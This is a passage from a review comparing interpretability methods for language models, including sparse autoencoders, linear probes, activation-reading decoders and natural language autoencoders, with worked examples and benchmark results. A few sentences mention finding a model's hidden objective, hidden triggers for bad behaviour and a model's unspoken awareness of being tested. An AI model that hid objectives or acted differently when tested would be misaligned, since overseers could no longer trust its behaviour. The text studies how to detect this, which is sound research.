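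The fully frozen versions did worse, explaining 58 and 60 per cent of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on causal editing. They matched or came close to the ordinary SAE only in a test of identifying a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from a single entry. The frozen decoder scored 0.70 on this test, the same as the ordinary SAE, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

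Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature. Requiring a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction still lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to raise its cosine with that feature from near 0 to about 0.6. The encoder is also free to learn. The frozen versions are a fairer test of chance, and their results suggest that reconstruction and causal editing do measure some learning, while a good single-entry score measures very little. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not as a judgment on SAEs.

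### What an intervention can show

Random directions score about 0.6 on causal editing, so a successful intervention needs careful interpretation. The two most common interventions are ablation, in which a researcher removes a feature, often by setting its strength to zero, and steering, in which the researcher adds the feature's direction to the activation.

Ablation and steering can both change the output through parts of the network that ordinary inputs never engage. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same value on real inputs, either 0 or 1, and a later neuron fires only if A exceeds B by more than 0.5. The later neuron therefore never fires on real inputs. If a researcher ablates B by setting it to 0 while A is 1, the later neuron fires and the output changes, but only because the ablation has put the network into a state that real inputs never produce. Steering in the direction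 that raises A and lowers B has the same result. This shows that the direction is sufficient to change the output, although the network never uses it in practice.

Replacing a feature with a typical value is often safer than setting it to zero. If B were set to its average value of 0.5, the later neuron would stay silent. Copying a value from another real input can also help, but not if the researcher copies only part of a pattern. If the researcher copied only B from an input on which both neurons are off, the later neuron would fire again.

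An ablation that has little effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". A small SAE trained on such sentences had features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one of them reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 points on the relevant sentences and hardly affected the rest. Removing fifteen at once lowered the average lead only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still preferred the right name 98 per cent of the time.

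Munigety concludes that the network has redundant ways of finding the name. But the number fifteen may exaggerate the redundancy, because the features are specific to names and most of those names don't occur in any one sentence. When Munigety reworded the sentences ("After Mary and John arrived at the park, it was John who handed a book to"), the features were nearly as active as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 points. The study covers only one task in one small model, but it shows that a feature can remain a reliable detector after losing much of its influence on the output.

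A steering experiment can also fail because the researcher pushes in the wrong direction. Suppose an activation is *x*₁ · (1, 0) + *x*₂ · (0.6, 0.8), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the strengths of two features. The dot product of the activation with (1, −0.75) is exactly *x*₁, because (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8). But adding (1, −0.75) to the activation raises *x*₁ by 1.56 and lowers *x*₂ by 0.94. To change *x*₁ alone, the researcher has to add a multiple of (1, 0). An SAE can provide one vector for measuring a feature and another for changing it, because it learns its encoder weights separately from its decoder directions.

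Some features are easier to name by their effects than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, but its label based on inputs had a detection score of only 0.6. They propose intervention scoring for such features. A judge model reads text that the model generated with and without the intervention, and the score is how much higher the label's log probability is given the altered text. They compare interventions only at equal strength, meaning an equal average shift in the model's predictions, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the same words, which are easy to label.

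### The tests for each kind of output

A group of neurons found by activation spectroscopy should first reappear in a fresh sample of inputs. Changing the group should then affect the output more than changing random groups of the same size and similar activity, and the effect should differ from the sum of the effects of changing each neuron alone. Reing and colleagues' main results on the emotion classifier lack these last two checks. If someone names the group, the name has to predict the neurons' joint state on new inputs.

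Researchers should check whether a direction from an SAE, or at least the region around it, reappears when the SAE is retrained with other seeds. The direction's label should have high recall and precision across several samples of passages in which the feature occurs at its natural frequency. To count as learned, the direction should be absent from a randomly initialized copy of the network or do something clearly simpler there. Steering along the direction should change the output as expected from its label, and more than steering equally strongly in a random direction does. Removing it should change the output on inputs where the feature is present and have little effect on others.

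A sentence from dataset featurization is an adequate description of texts if, in a new sample, it is true of the texts it is meant to describe and false of the others. To make a claim about a network, a researcher must also find activations that track the property the sentence describes and show by intervention that the network uses them. A sentence from a natural language autoencoder describes one activation, so recall and precision over many passages don't apply to it directly. Researchers can check its claims about the input against the text. To test its claims about what the model is doing, they need to make the kind of edit that Šekrst and Geld propose, and repeat it on prompts where the edit should have no effect.

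## How supervised probes and question-answering decoders compare

A researcher training a supervised probe starts with a name, such as "the text is about basketball", and trains the probe to find a direction that fits it. This avoids a step that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires, where someone has to name the directions after training.

### Training a probe

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects texts that have a property and texts that don't, runs the network on all of them and records an activation *h* from one layer, often at the last token. The probe turns each activation into a probability:

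*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *w* contains one weight per neuron and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels *y*, which are 1 for texts with the property and 0 for the others:

loss = average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

Suppose a layer has two neurons, *h* is (2, 1), *w* is (1, −0.5) and *b* is −0.5. The score is 1, so *p* is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the text has the property and 1.31 if it doesn't. Each training step changes *w* by a small multiple of (*y* − *p*) · *h*, so *w* changes most when *p* is far from *y*.

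### What a probe can learn instead

A high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. An activation of Google's Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 1,024 texts can almost always separate them perfectly into two classes, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and measure accuracy on texts the probe hasn't trained on.

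A probe trained to tell nouns from verbs could simply memorise which words are nouns, and it would still do well on new texts because they contain many of the same words. As a control, a researcher can assign each word one of two labels at random, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. If the control probe does about as well as the original, the original score shows only that the activations identify the word.

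Keeping the probe simple also helps. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the exclusive-or of two on/off neurons, which no weighted sum of them can detect. The probe's success therefore wouldn't show that the network had already computed it.

A classifier can sometimes detect a concept from the text alone, without using the network's activations. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that only counted words. Its average AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.914, compared with 0.940 for a linear probe on activations. To make the test harder, they had included texts that use a related word in the wrong sense, such as a text about lending banks when the concept is river banks.

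Labels can also correlate with an irrelevant detail. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a probe that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing. When run on 2.8 million tokens of other text, the probe was most active on punctuation. In the training data, ChatGPT's texts had more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts had more often ended in a space.

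### Probes on SAE features

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs improve probes. If an SAE has given a concept its own entry, a probe should need fewer examples to find it and cope better with wrong labels. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

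Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on a public SAE's encoding of each text's last activation. It used only the 16 or 128 SAE entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were five standard classifiers that took the activation itself as input, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

For each task, the researchers chose the classifier that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options, to test whether SAEs help someone who already has good alternatives. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. This can happen because the classifier that does best on validation data isn't always the best on test data.

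SAE probes also brought no average improvement when Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent or flipped up to half of the labels. On eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One SAE entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

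In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a weak baseline could produce such a result. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. This rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use each SAE feature's maximum activation over all tokens, while the ordinary probes still read only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes the option of a learned weighting over all tokens, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent.

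*Position* suggests a reason for these results. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks, and the SAE's imperfect reconstruction shows that the code has lost some information. The code could still make a concept easier to learn, but in these tests that benefit was too small to make up for the loss.

### Detecting and steering the same concepts

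Wu and colleagues compared methods on detection and steering. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the public labels of SAE entries. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which contained it. For steering, they pushed the activations along a method's direction while the model answered unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

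Difference in means, which Shafran and colleagues also used as a supervised baseline, subtracts one class's average activation from the other's. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction jointly for detection and steering. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small matrices that modify its weights.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
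| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE entry chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE entry chosen by its public label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The SAE's low detection score comes mainly from its labels. Choosing the SAE entry by using the training texts, instead of by its public label, closes about nine tenths of the gap to the linear probe. The test may also favour methods that use the training texts, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so a classifier could learn to recognise the writer. The evaluation also includes texts with a related word in the wrong sense. GPT-4o-mini wrote these too, which reduces the advantage, but they are not among the training texts.

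Better detection didn't lead to better steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A probe learns a direction for measuring a feature, which can differ from the best direction for changing it, as with (1, −0.75) and (1, 0) in the earlier example. In the difference in means, an unrelated feature cancels out if it is equally strong on average in both classes, which leaves the concept's direction. This may be why difference in means steered more than twice as well as the probe, even though they detected concepts equally well.

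Munigety found a similar mismatch among SAE features for names in GPT-2 small. When a feature responded more selectively to its name, removing it tended to affect the output less (a correlation of −0.56).

According to *Position*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to the negative results in 2025 by giving SAE research a lower priority.

### Better labels, better steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenge the steering result by replacing the public labels with tags that people gave their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each SAE entry, they measured how often it was active in a post and found the tag, such as "baseball", that this frequency predicted best. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and entries with little direct effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches.

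In Gemma 2 9B, entries chosen this way steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums, though not as well as prompting. A random sample of 100 entries with their public labels steered about as poorly as in AxBench. Dropping the requirement that entries directly affect the output made only a modest difference, so matching entries to tags was enough to find many that influence the model as their new names suggest.

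The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, where it applied to different concepts. Prompting also did better on the new tags than on the old labels, so the tags may be easier to work into an answer, and LoRA might have improved on them too. Keeping only the 50 best matches also makes the test easier than AxBench's, which used a random sample of concepts. The experiment does show that AxBench underestimated what SAE directions can do, but it needed thousands of human tags, which removes much of the benefit of an unsupervised method.

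### Discovering a concept or acting on a known one

*Position* reconciles the negative results with the successes of SAEs by separating two uses. Detection and steering act on a concept the researcher already knows, while discovery means finding out which concept matters, such as which property of a headline attracts readers. *Position* argues that SAEs are much better suited to discovery because they provide a long list of candidates that the researcher can filter.

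An SAE's errors also matter less in discovery than in detection. Once an SAE entry has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the texts for that concept directly and test whether it predicts the outcome, so the entry's errors don't affect that test. If the entry is used as the detector, every text where it misses the concept adds an error to the result.

The evidence supports part of this argument. A probe can't list unknown concepts, whereas Movva and colleagues used an SAE to find preferences they hadn't specified in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues' results are more mixed. One SAE entry that responded to ungrammatical text led them to suspect errors in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25 per cent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. An ordinary logistic regression also flagged this kind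 of error, so the discovery hadn't required an SAE. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE entry was considerably more accurate than the logistic regression, perhaps because the regression had learned from the wrong labels.

A probe can also reveal something unexpected about its own training data, as the ChatGPT probe did with punctuation. But a probe gives a single direction that mixes everything useful for the task, whereas an SAE can separate several influences.

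The argument is less convincing when the alternative is another unsupervised method. NLAs helped an automated investigator find a model's hidden objective, which is a discovery task, but SAEs didn't reliably help. *Position* therefore gives a good reason to choose an SAE over a probe when the concept is unknown, but not over an NLA or dataset featurization.

### Decoders that answer questions about activations

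A question-answering decoder is a language model that takes an activation and a question and generates an answer. As with a probe, the researcher decides what to ask, but one decoder can answer many questions without being retrained for each property.

Pan and colleagues introduced one such approach, LatentQA. It uses conversations in which an instruction establishes a fact about the assistant. In one example, the user asks the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The decoder receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. Karvonen and colleagues call such decoders activation oracles. They found that the decoders answer better if they first learn to recover text from activations, which is a more general task.

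Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared three starting points for a decoder for Claude Opus 4.6:

- an unmodified copy of the model
- the verbalizer of an NLA, taken from four stages of its training
- a copy trained to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before the activation, a method called PastLens.

All of them were then trained on Pan and colleagues' questions and tested on questions based on the tasks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used to test NLAs. Every decoder that started from a verbalizer did better than the one that started from the unmodified model. More NLA training didn't steadily improve results, and a verbalizer trained only on summaries sometimes did better than one also trained with reinforcement learning. PastLens often did as well with less compute. But after two or three million training sequences, PastLens decoders responded to one task with reconstructions of the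 preceding text instead of answering the question.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rephrased a question, scores moved by up to 10 per cent in either direction. One such change was from asking why the assistant gave an answer to asking whether it did so "out of ethical concern". The second version suggests an explanation, which a decoder could accept because it sounds plausible, whatever the activation encodes. In another case, a decoder answered a question about bypassing electronic locks with an invented explanation about memorable brand names.

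NLAs also produce false claims, but their prompt is the same for every activation and doesn't suggest a particular answer. When an NLA's explanation mentioned Russian before Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, nobody had asked about languages. A question-answering decoder would have needed a question about languages, which the researchers had no reason to ask. A "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" would also have been weaker evidence, because the question suggests the answer. A researcher could measure the question's influence by asking it again with activations from unrelated texts and checking whether the decoder still answers "yes".

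Decoders and NLAs are full language models, so they can infer things that the activation doesn't contain, which is another weakness that linear probes largely avoid. But they may also be able to read information that a linear probe would miss because it isn't stored along a direction. Conversely, a probe may detect some information that a language model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers for bad behaviour as a possible case.

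A linear probe also takes far less compute than an NLA. It computes one weighted sum per token, while an NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A probe is therefore better for continuous monitoring once a researcher knows what to look for.

### The methods side by side

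| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who supplies the name | Labels needed | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSpec | On/off states of a layer and one output | Groups of neurons with coefficients | Nobody | None | Came within 0.042 of the true influences among 96 noise neurons (Reing and colleagues) |
| SAE | Activations | Directions and their strengths | A person or language model, afterwards | None for training | Entries matched to human tags steered a model towards those tags (Jørgensen and Hansen) |
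| Dataset featurization | Texts | Sentences, each true or false of every text | GPT-4o, before selection | None | Ten sentences separated unseen DBpedia classes with 98.6% accuracy (Bravansky and colleagues) |
| NLA | One activation | A few paragraphs of text | The verbalizer | None, but summaries from another model | Changing "reward" to "penalty" shifted answers as predicted (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |
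| Linear probe | Activations | One direction and a probability | The researcher, beforehand | Examples with and without the property | Detected concepts in new texts with an average AUC of 0.940 (Wu and colleagues) |
| Question-answering decoder | Activations and a question | An answer in words | The researcher and the decoder | Questions with known answers | Training on activations first improved answers on unfamiliar tasks (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |

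These tests measure different things, so they don't rank the methods. Researchers have compared SAEs directly with probes and with NLAs. They appear never to have compared ActSpec directly with any of the other five methods, or dataset featurization with SAEs, NLAs, probes or decoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that linear probes might also detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, but they don't compare one with their NLA.

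The emotion classifier that Reing and colleagues used would be a practical place to start. Researchers could train an SAE and a probe for each emotion on the same layer, then change the activations by equal amounts along the SAE's directions, along the probes' directions and in ActSpec's groups. This experiment would show which method best identifies what the classifier uses, and whether ActSpec finds joint effects that the SAE and probes miss.
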